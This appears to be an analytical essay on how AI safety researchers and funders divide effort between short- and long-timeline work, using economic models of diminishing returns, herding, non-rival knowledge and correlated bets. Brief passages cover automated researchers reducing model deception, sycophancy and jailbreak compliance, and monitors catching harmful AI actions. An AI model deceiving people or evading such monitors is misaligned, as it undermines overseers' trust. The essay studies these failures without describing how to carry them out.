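A common funder can lead researchers to do similar work without changing their beliefs. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking in these areas writes that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world isn't ready. The funder's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that as their timelines shorten, they have turned towards recruiting people to fill specific gaps, and that they had to close an open call for proposals to make time for this. A researcher whose own median estimate for transformative AI is 2040 could reasonably conclude that a proposal with quick results has a better chance of funding.

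Nobody knows how often researchers adjust their plans in this way. Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, reports that he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He proposes a sensible test of whether a field relies too much on one funder, asking whether anyone else could become a grantee's main source of money if the largest funder left. He says that often nobody could. Lewars acknowledges that he would benefit if donors spread their money more widely, since he advises wealthy donors and runs a small fund.

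Social ties can have a similar effect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that research gathers in a few clusters because researchers and their funders live and work in a few buildings in a handful of cities. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is part of that circle, which makes the criticism more credible. But the article's main example is interpretability, and people who use the same method may have very different timelines in mind.

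Belief in short timelines can also discourage academic publishing, which would help the belief persist. Transformer reports that Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, says someone who expects AI to take off within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. It also reports that others skip academic conferences because even the fastest take about three months to publish anything. Researchers who do this hear less from outsiders, including those most likely to tell them they have more time than they think.

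More funders would make each grantee less dependent on a single opinion. But Lewars concedes that new foundations may add little variety of opinion if they hire people who already think alike.

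## Dividing researchers between short-timeline and long-timeline work

Whether too many people work on short timelines depends on how much each extra person adds, as well as on how many there already are. Each extra dollar in a trade lowers its return, and each extra researcher probably adds less too, because the first people to study a scenario can take the easiest and most important problems.

### Splitting 100 researchers

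Suppose a field has 100 equally able researchers, each of whom prepares for either short or long timelines. If x of them work on a scenario, the value of their work is

(probability × scenario leverage) × log x.

Because returns are logarithmic, every doubling of researchers adds the same amount, so going from 5 people to 10 does as much good as going from 50 to 100. If a scenario's weight is its probability times its scenario leverage, one more researcher adds roughly the weight divided by x, the number of researchers already working on it.

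In the earlier example, a 30% chance of short timelines and threefold scenario leverage give weights of 0.9 for short timelines and 0.7 for long ones. The best split is where one more researcher would add the same value on either side. If x of 100 researchers work on short timelines, this happens when 0.9/x = 0.7/(100 − x), which puts about 56 on short timelines and 44 on long ones, in proportion to the weights.

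| Short / long | Value of one more researcher on short timelines | Value of one more on long timelines | Researchers who could do as much at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 / 44 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 100 |
| 70 / 30 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 96 |
| 80 / 20 | 0.011 | 0.035 | 87 |
| 90 / 10 | 0.010 | 0.070 | 68 |

If 90 of 100 researchers work on short timelines and 10 on long ones, one more researcher is worth seven times as much on long timelines as on short, and the field wastes almost a third of its people. A split of 70 to 30 wastes only 4%. The split therefore doesn't have to be exactly right, which helps because the inputs are guesses. If scenario leverage is 1.5 instead of 3, for example, only 39 of the 100 should work on short timelines.

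Each of the 90 people in the last row may be right that short timelines have the greater weight, but fail to account for how many others have acted on the same belief.

### How fast returns fall

The best split depends heavily on how quickly returns fall as more researchers join. If returns didn't fall at all, each researcher would add 0.9 on short timelines and 0.7 on long ones, so all 100 should work on short timelines, even though long ones are more than twice as likely.

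The economist Robin Hanson argued for spreading attention across scenarios in a post called "Idea Talkers Clump", which Book and Sword's *Why Does Research Clump?* quotes. Hanson had written a book about a future in which the first human-level AI is an emulation of a human brain, and readers were angry with him for studying what they considered the wrong scenario. He estimated that AI built from ordinary code got at least 100 times as much attention as emulations, and he very much doubted that it was 100 times as likely. He also claimed that attention should be spread more evenly than probability, because the first people to study a scenario make the fastest progress.

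That claim is true only if returns fall quickly enough. With logarithmic returns and equal leverage across scenarios, each scenario should get attention in proportion to its probability. The last column of the table applies this to a scenario with 1% of its rival's weight, which is close to Hanson's own example.

| Value of x researchers | Best split for weights of 0.9 and 0.7 | People on the unlikely scenario for every 10,000 on its rival |
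|---|---|---|
| x (returns don't fall) | 100 / 0 | 0 |
| √x | 62 / 38 | 1 |
| log x | 56 / 44 | 100 |
| 1 − 1/x | 53 / 47 | 1,000 |

Hanson wanted "much more than 1% of thinkers" on such a scenario, which fits the last row but not the others.

The philosopher Anders Sandberg tested Hanson's claim with the square-root curve in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*. He simulated many sets of scenarios and found that someone who knows the probabilities should favour likely scenarios more than in proportion to their probability. When the probabilities were pure guesswork, an even split was best. Dividing effort in proportion to the estimated probabilities was best when the estimates were about three-quarters noise. Sandberg still agreed with Hanson, because he thinks that returns to studying the future fall steeply and that the number of possible scenarios is very large.

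Returns can also rise at first. Book and Sword, written by an ancient historian, defends clumping because people who work on the same topic read each other's work and catch each other's mistakes. If ten isolated people can't check each other's work well, an eleventh may add less than the logarithm implies, and the field might need to move a whole group. Hanson considered whether returns might rise at first but saw little evidence of it in his own area. He found that returns fell sharply even while he was writing a single book. Nobody seems to have measured the curve for AI safety.

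### People who will join later

If timelines are long, more researchers will have time to join before transformative AI arrives. Suppose 60 people, each as useful as a current researcher, will join only in that case. The value of work on long timelines becomes 0.7 × log(100 − x + 60), and the best plan divides 160 people in the ratio 0.9 to 0.7, or 90 to 70. Since 60 of those 70 will come later, 90 of today's 100 researchers should work on short timelines and 10 on long ones, the same split that wasted almost a third of the field when no one joined later.

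If at least 78 people will join later, all 100 researchers should work on short timelines today. The actual field may grow much more. At the 20% annual growth rate used earlier, it would do more than ten times as much work from 2028 to 2035 as in 2026 and 2027. Taken literally, this implies that nobody should work on long timelines now.

But the model assumes that the latecomers will arrive whatever today's researchers do. In practice, some people who prepare for long timelines spend their time recruiting and training. Suppose each long-timeline researcher brings in six others. The long-timeline side then always has seven times its present number. Because log 7x is log 7 + log x, this only adds a constant, so the best split is again 56 to 44. At 90 to 10, the ten people on long timelines would bring in 60 others, as many as before, but adding an eleventh would again be worth seven times as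 much as adding another researcher on short timelines.

| Who joins later | Best split today |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 / 44 |
| 60 people, if timelines are long | 90 / 10 |
| 60 people with a 50% chance, if timelines are long | 65 / 35 |
| Six recruits for each person now on long timelines | 56 / 44 |
| 60 people in either scenario | 64 / 36 |

In the third row, where the number of latecomers is uncertain, a 65 to 35 split is better than the 73 to 27 split that someone planning for the average of 30 latecomers would choose, because the field loses more if nobody comes than it gains if all 60 do. The latecomers may also be less useful than today's researchers for some work, such as slow projects that have to start now.

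This calculation can also count neglectedness twice. People often argue that short timelines have more scenario leverage because fewer people will have worked on them by the time it matters. The formula already includes this, since the curve gives a researcher more value where there are fewer others, and the 60 latecomers join only one side. The threefold scenario leverage therefore has to compare what the same number of people would achieve in each scenario.

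If neglectedness accounted for a factor of 1.5 in the threefold advantage, leaving a factor of 2 from everything else, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.7. With the 60 latecomers, the best split would be 74 to 26 instead of 90 to 10. If neglectedness accounted for the whole advantage, the best split would be 48 to 52. Anyone using a multiplier from a survey or an essay would first need to know what its author included in it.

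### AI systems as later researchers

Some of the later researchers may be AI systems. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) raised the question of whether AI models could speed up alignment research as they were already speeding up AI development. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports on its *Alignment Science Blog* that its agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, which was how to train a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it.

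Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried this on a wider range of problems. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten common failures to fix, one at a time, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, the automated researchers searched for training methods that raised a model's score on a benchmark for that failure without making the model much less capable.

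The methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't seen, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had worked on. According to Anthropic, the automated researchers closed 85% of the safety gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. The difference is large, but it concerns a single failure and was reported by the company that makes the model.

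Chen and colleagues chose these failures partly because benchmarks can measure them, so an agent can try many changes and keep whichever raises the score. They contrast these failures with problems that are hard to supervise, such as overseeing a system that knows more than its overseers, or getting a model to reveal what it knows. If AI labour becomes plentiful for measurable problems but stays scarce for hard-to-supervise ones, today's researchers should move towards the hard-to-supervise problems, whichever timeline they have in mind.

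The effect on the split between timelines is harder to work out. AI systems don't need ten years to grow up, finish a degree and change careers before doing research, so many of them could be working before transformative AI arrives, even if it arrives soon. If the 60 latecomers are AI systems that will join in either scenario, the best split is 64 to 36, much closer to the original answer than to 90 to 10. Long timelines would leave more time to use these systems and check their work, which is a reason to move some of today's researchers back to short-timeline work. A researcher who expects AI to do most of the later work therefore can't count that work only in the long-timeline scenario.

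### Why individuals miss the best split

Researchers who agreed on all these numbers could still divide themselves badly, because each one chooses separately. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) illustrates the problem with a story about chemists who want to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can study it with X-rays or build models by guesswork. Everyone agrees that any one chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so everyone uses them. But only model building could have found the structure, so the chemists still haven't found it.

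Kitcher gave each method a chance of success that rises with the number of people using it, n, and levels off at a ceiling, p:

p × (1 − e^(−kn)).

The constant k measures how quickly the method's chance of success rises with effort. Suppose there are 100 chemists, the ceilings are 60% for X-rays and 30% for model building, and k is 0.05, so each extra chemist closes about 5% of the remaining distance to the ceiling. Kitcher assumes that at most one method will work, so the chance that either works is the sum of the two chances.

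| What each chemist does | X-rays | Model building | Chance that someone succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
| Tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |
| Follows the best plan for the group | 57 | 43 | 83% |

The prize-seekers in the second row do almost as well as the group could. If everyone using the winning method has an equal chance at the prize, each chemist has a 0.6% chance of winning when all 100 work on X-rays. The first to switch to model building would have about a 1.5% chance. Others follow until nobody can gain by switching. Slightly too many stay with X-rays because, like investors who overfill a trade, each chemist compares their own chance of winning with each method and ignores how much they add to the group's chance of success.

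Kitcher thinks people who stuck with unpromising ideas have helped the sciences. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force was strong enough to move continents. A few geologists kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology benefited.

Prize-seekers may also stay with a crowded method when a few of them would do better by leaving together. Suppose that each method makes slow progress until enough people have joined, and needs 20 people to reach its ceiling. When all 100 chemists use X-rays, each has a 0.60% chance of winning. One who leaves alone has only a 0.2% chance, so nobody leaves, but if three leave together, each has a chance of about 0.61%. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once. In AI safety, a large funder or the head of an organisation could move a group to work on long timelines.

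Science's priority rule, which gives credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, works something like Kitcher's prize. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that the rule helps spread scientists efficiently over research programmes. A promising programme attracts people, but each rival already working on it lowers a newcomer's chance of being first. The rule works best when a second success would add little, as when two teams find the same molecule's structure. It works less well when two results are useful together, since two treatments for a disease may help different patients and two safety methods may catch different failures.

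Strevens later studied how the rule can go wrong, in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). He defines herding as one programme having far more researchers than would be best. If scientists are biased towards a programme, the growing competition there may deter some of them, but it doesn't remove the whole excess.

Competition for credit probably does little to correct an uneven split between short-timeline and long-timeline work. A researcher who prepares for 2040 may have few rivals, but might have to wait until the 2030s before anyone can tell whether the work was useful. Employers and funders hand out jobs and grants now, and if they mostly value short-timeline work, having fewer rivals doesn't help a long-timeline researcher much.

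In Kitcher's and Strevens's models, scientists also know how many people work on each project and how its chance of success depends on that number, as Weisberg (2013) points out in *Modeling herding behavior and its risks*. On his page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg says that he and Ryan Muldoon found that slightly weakening two of the models' key assumptions leads to qualitatively different behaviour. AI safety researchers don't even have a count of how many of them do short-timeline or long-timeline work.

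Weisberg and Muldoon built a simulation in which scientists know much less. Each place on a map represents a way of doing research, and its height shows how significant the results are. "Followers" look at neighbouring places that others have tried and move to the best one. "Mavericks" prefer places nobody has tried. A group of 400 mavericks explored 90% of the significant places in 200 rounds. The same number of followers explored 17% in 1,000 rounds, because they clustered in places of low significance. The contrast is extreme partly because these mavericks need no grants and never have to build on anyone's results. Weisberg thinks real scientists are more often like followers, since they need grants and each other's results.

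Scientists may cluster even without copying anyone. *Maximizing the value of science* (Mandler, 2011) models scientists who share all their information and each choose the project with the highest expected value. They tend to stay in existing fields because a new field is risky. Suppose a project in an existing field is worth 1, and projects in a new field are equally likely to be worth 4 each or −4 each. The first scientist to choose expects 0 from the new field, so they stay in the existing one. But if ten scientists work one after another and the first tries the new field, the other nine can join if it succeeds and stay in the existing field if it fails. Trying the new field is then worth 40 or 5 in total, an average of 22.5, against 10 if everyone stays.

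Mandler's historical example is particle physics. By the late 1960s many physicists had given up on quantum field theory in favour of a fashionable alternative. A Soviet group, largely out of touch with the fashion, kept working on ideas that later became part of the standard model. Mandler concludes that less communication can sometimes help a science. Rewarding scientists for citations might also encourage them to start new fields, but it doesn't always, because a new field attracts many citations only after it succeeds.

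### Careers and disease genes

Citations can keep researchers on a topic after it has started to look bad. In *Academic Bubbles*, Lowery, Sockin and Tranchero (2026) model researchers who either look for new topics or work on existing ones. Researchers get credit when a topic turns out to matter, and they also collect citations while working on it, but they earn none while looking for a new one. When bad news arrives about a topic, those who care enough about their careers keep working on it, even though society would do better if everyone dropped it. Lowery and colleagues call this an academic bubble.

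Rewarding researchers only for topics that turn out to matter would end the bubbles, but it could also stop the research, because each researcher would bear a lot of risk and be tempted to let others do the work. Citations insure researchers against that risk, so in this model universities may reasonably put up with some bubbles.

Lowery and colleagues tested the model on 857,025 papers about human genes, published between 1980 and 2018. They judged a gene's importance from studies that scan the whole genome for links to disease, because those studies don't depend on which genes were already popular. Papers on less-studied genes received about 0.2 fewer citations a year than papers on well-studied genes of similar importance, or around 7% of the average of 2.85. This gives a young researcher who cares about citations a reason, though not a very strong one, to choose a popular topic.

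Well-studied genes might attract more citations because they matter in ways the genome scans miss. To account for this, Lowery and colleagues used the fact that scientists study human genes more if mice have a matching gene. They estimated a penalty of about 7 to 11 citations a year with this method, but a typical paper receives fewer than 3, so it can't lose that many. A matching mouse gene may also make a paper more useful to other scientists, and so more cited, however crowded the gene is. These two problems make the smaller figure easier to believe.

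The differences between researchers fit the model better. Senior scientists and those employed directly by the US National Institutes of Health worked on less crowded genes, as the model predicts for people who need citations less. There is weaker evidence that scientists outside the top ten universities did too. AI safety has many people at the start of their careers, who should feel the most pressure to work on crowded topics. Some of them care less about citations than geneticists do, but their need for grants and jobs can have the same effect.

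So far, the genetics data support the claim that career incentives draw researchers to crowded topics. Lowery and colleagues haven't yet tested whether researchers stay with those topics after bad news. They plan to look at how researchers respond when a new genome-wide study comes out.

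## What changes because knowledge is non-rival

A fund that copies another fund's trade takes some of its profit, but a research team that uses another team's published result takes nothing from it, except perhaps some credit. Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others, and non-rival if it doesn't. The economist Paul Romer put this distinction at the centre of the theory of economic growth. One of his favourite examples, according to *Paul Romer* (Jones, 2019), was oral rehydration therapy, a mixture of water, sugar and salts that keeps children with diarrhoea from dying of dehydration. Once somebody had found the recipe, any number of parents could use it.

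A trading idea is non-rival too. A thousand funds can all know that the class B shares in the earlier example are cheap compared with the class A shares. But the $8 gap between the prices is rival. Each fund's orders leave less of it for the others, so investors who read about an anomaly can use up its return. The benefit of a safety method isn't used up this way. If ten AI companies adopt a good method for catching deceptive models, all ten have safer models.

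Jones points out that patents and trade secrets can keep people from using a non-rival idea, at least for a while. Funds have good reason to be secretive, as LTCM was when it split its trades between banks. Safety researchers usually want others to use their work, though an AI company might hide a safety method that also improved its product.

### A formula for new ideas

Economists often describe the growth of knowledge with the formula

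new ideas per year = d × L^a × A^b,

where L is the number of researchers, A is the existing stock of knowledge and d is a constant. Romer's own version, from 1990, set both a and b to 1. It implied that knowledge would grow at a faster percentage rate as the number of researchers rose, which hasn't happened. Bloom, Jones and colleagues describe growth as the number of researchers, which is rising, times their productivity, which is falling. For computer chips, as Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, reports, doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to need 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Jones's version of the formula therefore lets a and b take other values.

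If a is below 1, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With a = 0.75, doubling the number of researchers multiplies new ideas by 1.68 instead of 2, and one more researcher adds 75% as much as the average one. In the formula, an extra researcher always adds something as long as a is above 0, so this crowding is milder than in the worked example of a trade, where the sixth billion dollars reduced investors' total profit from $250 million to $240 million.

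The exponent b describes how past discoveries affect new ones. In *Growth and Ideas*, Jones (2004) compares research to fishing in a pond stocked with 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. If so, b is below 0. If earlier work instead gives researchers better tools and concepts, b is above 0.

Building on other people's work takes time, so the benefit of a larger field depends partly on how much time the field has. Suppose a is 0.75 and b is 0.5, and a field of 100 researchers starts with 100 units of knowledge and initially adds 20 units a year.

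| Years of work | New knowledge from 100 researchers | New knowledge from 200 researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44 | 79 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 300 | 619 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 800 | 1,804 | 2.3 |

Over two years, the larger field loses more to duplication than it gains from having more results to build on. After about eight years, the gain is larger, and the 200 researchers have produced more than twice as much as 100 would have. If research went on indefinitely, the ratio of the larger field's output to the smaller's would approach 2^(a/(1 − b)), or 2.8. If b is below 1 and a + b is greater than 1, doubling the field eventually more than doubles its results. A field that has only two years therefore gets less out of each extra person than one that has twenty, even with the same people and problems.

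### What the estimates can and can't tell

Nobody seems to have estimated a and b for AI safety. For other fields, Jones gives figures for the US economy and for computer chips. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have been improving for years. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) surveys published studies and gives an average for a, and *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2018) does the same for b.

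| What the estimate covers | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1 (assumed) | about −2 |
| Transistors on a computer chip | 1 (assumed) | about 0.8 |
| Stockfish | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Average of published studies | about 0.2 | just under 1 |

If a is 0.2, doubling the number of researchers produces only 15% more new ideas in the short run. The long-run estimates also differ. The sum of a and b is far below 1 for the US economy, slightly below 1 for Stockfish and well above 1 for computer chips.

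Most of these numbers are shaky. In the US data, research effort and productivity rose together so smoothly that Erdil and colleagues couldn't separate duplication from ideas getting harder to find. They couldn't rule out that a is 0, which would mean the number of researchers made no difference. Their Stockfish estimates are more precise, but they measure effort by the number of tests run each day, so they show the effect of more testing, not more people. People may also put more effort into an area because it looks promising, which could bias the estimates in either direction. Sequeira and Neves found signs that journals favour some results over others, and that estimates of a tend to be higher in studies that measure research effort by labour.

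The value of b also depends on the unit used to measure progress. A chess program's progress can be measured in rating points or in how much less computing power it needs to play equally well. A steady gain in rating points corresponds to an exponential gain in efficiency, so b differs between the two measures. Alignment research has no agreed unit of progress.

Even the shape of the curve is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an alternative in which the growth rate of knowledge depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers, much like the curve used earlier to divide 100 researchers between timelines. Doubling from 100 researchers to 200 then raises the growth rate by 15%, the same as with a = 0.2, but doubling from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 10%.

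### When a larger crowd helps

Repeating someone's work can be useful if it reveals a mistake, though the formula counts duplication as waste. Suppose a published method has a 20% chance of being wrong, checking it takes one team six months, and any team that builds on a wrong method loses a year. If two teams plan to build on the method, a check saves them an average of 0.4 team-years but takes 0.5, so it isn't worth doing. If ten teams plan to, it saves an average of 2 team-years and still takes 0.5. The check becomes worthwhile as the topic gets more crowded because every team can use the result.

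The same is true of shared tools. If a programmer spends two years on software that saves each user a month of work a year, 24 users are enough to make up for the programmer's time within a year. Having more critics also helps. If each reader of a paper has a 5% chance of spotting a serious flaw, the chance that at least one reader spots it is 40% with ten readers and 92% with fifty, provided they don't all have the same blind spots.

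Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability, raised the possibility of increasing returns in a comment on Pragmatic AI Safety, a 2022 series of posts. The series had argued, by analogy with investing, that a field shouldn't put everything into its most promising option. Nanda thought the analogy was mistaken. Investors accept a lower expected return in exchange for less risk, but people in AI safety want to reduce the chance of a catastrophe as much as possible, so they probably don't care about variance as such. The choice of topic should then depend on how much each extra person adds to it and how well it suits that person. Nanda said he was much more productive at interpretability than at anything else he had tried.

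Nanda expected returns to rise at first, because doing research completely alone is very hard, and to fall later. He didn't find it obvious when they would start to fall, because AI safety was so small compared with machine learning as a whole. He still leaned towards a diverse portfolio, mainly because trying different things is informative.

His point about size matters more for the field as a whole than for any one topic. By the estimate given earlier, the field had about 600 technical safety researchers in 2025. If 300 of them worked on one topic and the rest were spread evenly over 30 others, the large topic could be past the point where returns start to fall while the small ones, with ten people each, hadn't reached it.

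Nanda also suggested that alignment work might reduce risk only once it is fully mature, in which case it could be right to put everyone on the approach most likely to work. Suppose a field can do 1,000 person-years of work before transformative AI arrives, and it has two approaches, each taking 800 person-years to complete. Once complete, one has a 40% chance of working and the other has a 30% chance. An even split leaves both unfinished and achieves nothing, while putting everyone on the better approach gives a 40% chance of success. If each approach took only 400 person-years, the field could finish both and have a 70% chance of success, assuming at most one of them can work. But much safety work is useful before it is complete. For example, a monitoring system that catches half of an AI's harmful actions is much better than none.

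### When it still wastes effort

Researchers can spend years rediscovering what others already know. This happened with non-rivalry itself. As Jones recounts, Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1813 that someone who lights a candle from his "receives light without darkening me". In the 1960s several economists worked out much of what this meant for economic growth, but by the mid-1980s many graduate programmes had stopped teaching their results. Romer and others then rediscovered some of them. Publishing the earlier work had helped only people who knew about it.

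Unpublished work, which may be more common among people who expect AI soon, causes the same problem more directly. If five teams each spend six months finding out that a method fails, a short note from the first team could have saved the other four a combined two years of work. Teams are less likely to write up failures than successes, since failures bring them less credit.

Researchers also need rival resources, such as a mentor's time, and newcomers take these from the people already there. Jones notes that a scientist can't work on two projects at once, even though two scientists can use the same idea. A mentor with ten hours a week can give five trainees two hours each or ten trainees one hour each. If one hour isn't enough to keep a beginner on track, the ten trainees may produce less than the five would.

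Computing power is also rival. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research, so more for one leaves less for the others. Its main scenario assumes that safety gets 5%. Experiments can use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs.

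How much a shortage of computing power matters depends on whether extra people can make up for it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examined this for AI development using two models, with opposite results. Researchers could easily substitute for computing power in the first model, but hardly at all in the second, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced systems. If safety research on large AI models resembles the second case, hiring more people without buying more computing power would achieve almost nothing. Theoretical work, such as proving theorems about idealised agents, wouldn't be limited in this way.

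Access to AI models is only partly rival. A company can easily copy a model for outside researchers, but running the copy takes computing power, and supervising the researchers takes staff time. The company can also refuse access. A topic that depends on one company's unreleased model may therefore have room for only a dozen researchers, while thousands could study a model that anyone can download.

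### When AI arrives later than expected

A fund that bets on the right event but the wrong date can lose all its money before the event happens. When research is aimed at the wrong date, people can still use the results years later. Greenblatt expects work focused on short timelines to transfer "pretty well" to longer ones in most areas, but thinks that work for long timelines tends to be less useful if AI arrives soon. Nobody seems to have tested this judgement by following projects over time.

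Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found training methods that also worked on larger models, which gives Greenblatt some support. But a model a few times larger is a small step compared with ten years of progress, and the larger models were of a kind that exists today. Much early alignment work later seemed unlikely to be useful, which supports the other half of his claim.

Work that depends on the details of one model quickly becomes outdated. A list of prompts that get around a model's safety training loses most of its value once developers have trained the next model to resist them. A test of whether AI can perform some dangerous task stops being informative when every new model passes it. The methods for finding such prompts or designing the tests may stay useful for longer. The chess engine Stockfish is a similar case. It improved suddenly in 2020, when its developers began using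 a neural network to judge positions. The network took over from hand-written rules that they had spent years refining, but they kept testing new versions on the same shared platform.

A lopsided field wastes much less effort if even part of its work transfers between scenarios. The table shows the earlier example of 100 researchers, with weights of 0.9 for short timelines and 0.7 for long ones, but with some of the work now counting in both scenarios.

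| Short-timeline work that is useful if AI comes late | Long-timeline work that is useful if AI comes soon | Best split, short / long | Share of the field that a 90/10 split wastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 56 / 44 | 32% |
| 25% | None | 75 / 25 | 3% |
| 50% | 25% | 98 / 2 | Less than 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 69 / 31 | 1% |

Without transfer, only ten people's work counts if AI comes late. If a quarter of the short-timeline work also counts, the other 90 people contribute as much as 22.5 long-timeline researchers, and the waste falls from 32% to 3%. Greenblatt's view resembles the third row, where almost everyone should work on short timelines. If work transfers equally well in both directions, the best split is much more even, but missing it wastes very little.

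The model may overstate the value of transfer because some results save less work later than they take to produce now. In the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a company's computing power quadruples in a year, so an experiment that takes 40% of it today would take 10% a year later. If AI arrives late, researchers could have waited and run the experiment with a much smaller share of the company's computing power.

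The model also assumes that enough short-timeline work can replace any long-timeline work. But a thousand papers on today's models can't replace negotiating an international agreement over ten years or training a generation of researchers. If a good outcome in the long-timeline scenario depends on projects like these, having only ten of 100 people work on them could be as harmful as the first row suggests.

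## Shared assumptions: how research bets fail together

LTCM's trades looked unrelated but lost money together because other funds held them too. Research projects that depend on the same assumption are also correlated bets, meaning they tend to succeed or fail together. If the assumption turns out to be false, they can all fail.

Suppose a field has ten projects, each with a 10% chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. Now suppose all ten assume transformative AI will arrive within five years, and the chance of that is 20%. If it does, each project independently has a 50% chance of success, and if it doesn't, they all fail. Each project still has a 10% chance of success, and the expected number of successes is still one, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 65%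 to about 20%.

If the ten projects share an assumption, there is about an 80% chance that they all fail and a 20% chance that about five succeed. Two independent projects would have almost the same chance of producing at least one success (19%). A funder who judged each proposal separately wouldn't notice this shared risk, because each project still has a 10% chance of success.

Moving even one project to a different assumption helps the field a lot. In the table, each assumption has a 20% chance of being true, independently of the others.

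| How the ten projects divide | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| All ten share one assumption | 20% |
| Nine share one, the tenth has its own | 28% |
| Five share one, five share another | 35% |
| Five pairs, each with its own assumption | 56% |
| Each project has its own | 65% |

If nine projects already share an assumption, a tenth that shares it raises the chance of at least one success by only 0.02 percentage points, because the other nine will almost certainly include a success if the assumption is true. An independent project with a 1% chance of success would raise it by 0.8 points, about 40 times as much.

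These figures are pessimistic because they give a project no chance of success if its assumption is false. Suppose instead that each of the ten succeeds 30% of the time if AI arrives within five years and 5% of the time if it doesn't. The average is still 10%, but the chance of at least one success rises from 20% to 52%. Even a small chance of success if AI takes longer therefore makes it much less likely that all ten projects fail.

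### When it pays to spread bets

*Uncorrelated Bets* argues that effective altruists should spread their bets, and illustrates this with a made-up example of two shares. Each year, the first has a 95% chance of growing tenfold and a 5% chance of becoming worthless, while the second is equally likely to keep its value or double. The first has a much higher average return, but someone who puts all their money into it every year will probably have lost everything after 14 years. Someone who splits their money equally between the two each year never loses more than half of it in a year, and typically multiplies their money about fivefold annually.

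One commenter replied that this doesn't apply to most charity. Investors reinvest their winnings, but the benefits of a charity mostly go straight to the people it helps. The commenter concluded that donors should simply choose the bets with the highest expected value.

The commenter is right if every success saves another 1,000 lives, since the ten projects then save 1,000 lives on average whether or not they share an assumption. But if all ten are looking for a cure for the same disease and one cure is enough, the post is right that independence matters, because it more than triples the chance of finding a cure.

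The post is also right about money that people reinvest, although putting everything into the riskier share still gives the highest average wealth, because the fortunes are enormous in the cases where it never fails. Spreading the money is better for anyone who wouldn't get much more good out of a fortune a billion times larger.

Other commenters looked for things in charity that compound, as money does in a fund. One suggested people and reputation, since good people with a good reputation attract more good people. Another pointed out that a project may close if nobody funds it. Suppose project X does 10 units of good a year and project Y does 8, but there is a 30% chance of learning next year that Y can do 20. Moving a tenth of the budget from X to Y loses 0.2 units this year. If that keeps Y open, it gains an average of 3 units next year, even though the benefits add up without compounding.

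A commenter from Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, said its climate grants aim for negatively correlated bets, where one is more useful when another fails. It does this because each extra degree of warming does more damage than the last. Suppose damage equals the square of warming in degrees. Warming will be 3 degrees if two projects both fail, and each has a 50% chance of lowering it by 1 degree. Average warming is 2 degrees however the projects are correlated, but average damage is 5 if they succeed or fail together, 4.5 if they are independent, and 4 if exactly one always succeeds.

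The post's author replied that all of the fund's grants tried to limit climate change and none helped people adapt to it. The Founders Pledge commenter agreed that adaptation could be worth adding if there were promising options.

Sharing an assumption can even help if a field needs several successes at once.

| Successes needed | Ten independent projects | Ten projects with one shared assumption |
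|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 20% |
| 3 | 7% | 19% |

Some AI safety problems need only one research bet to succeed, while others need several to succeed together. One reliable way to tell whether a model is lying might be enough, so researchers looking for one should try methods that rely on different assumptions. But if a plan for the early arrival of advanced AI needs a monitoring method, secure computers and a law, all three have to be ready in the same scenario. Having one ready for 2028 and the other two for 2040 would be little use.

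### Safety methods that fail for the same reason

AI companies can combine several imperfect safety methods, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. It works much less well if the methods fail under the same conditions.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) explains the problem with the protective systems at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. If a single cause can defeat two barriers at once with probability c, and otherwise they fail independently with probabilities q1 and q2, the chance that both fail is

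c + (1 − c) × q1 × q2.

Suppose each barrier fails 1% of the time. Without a common cause, both fail 0.01% of the time. A common cause that makes both fail 0.1% of the time raises that to 0.11%. Making each barrier ten times more reliable would then lower it only to 0.10%. According to the paper, even an independent barrier is not enough if it fails too often or acts too late.

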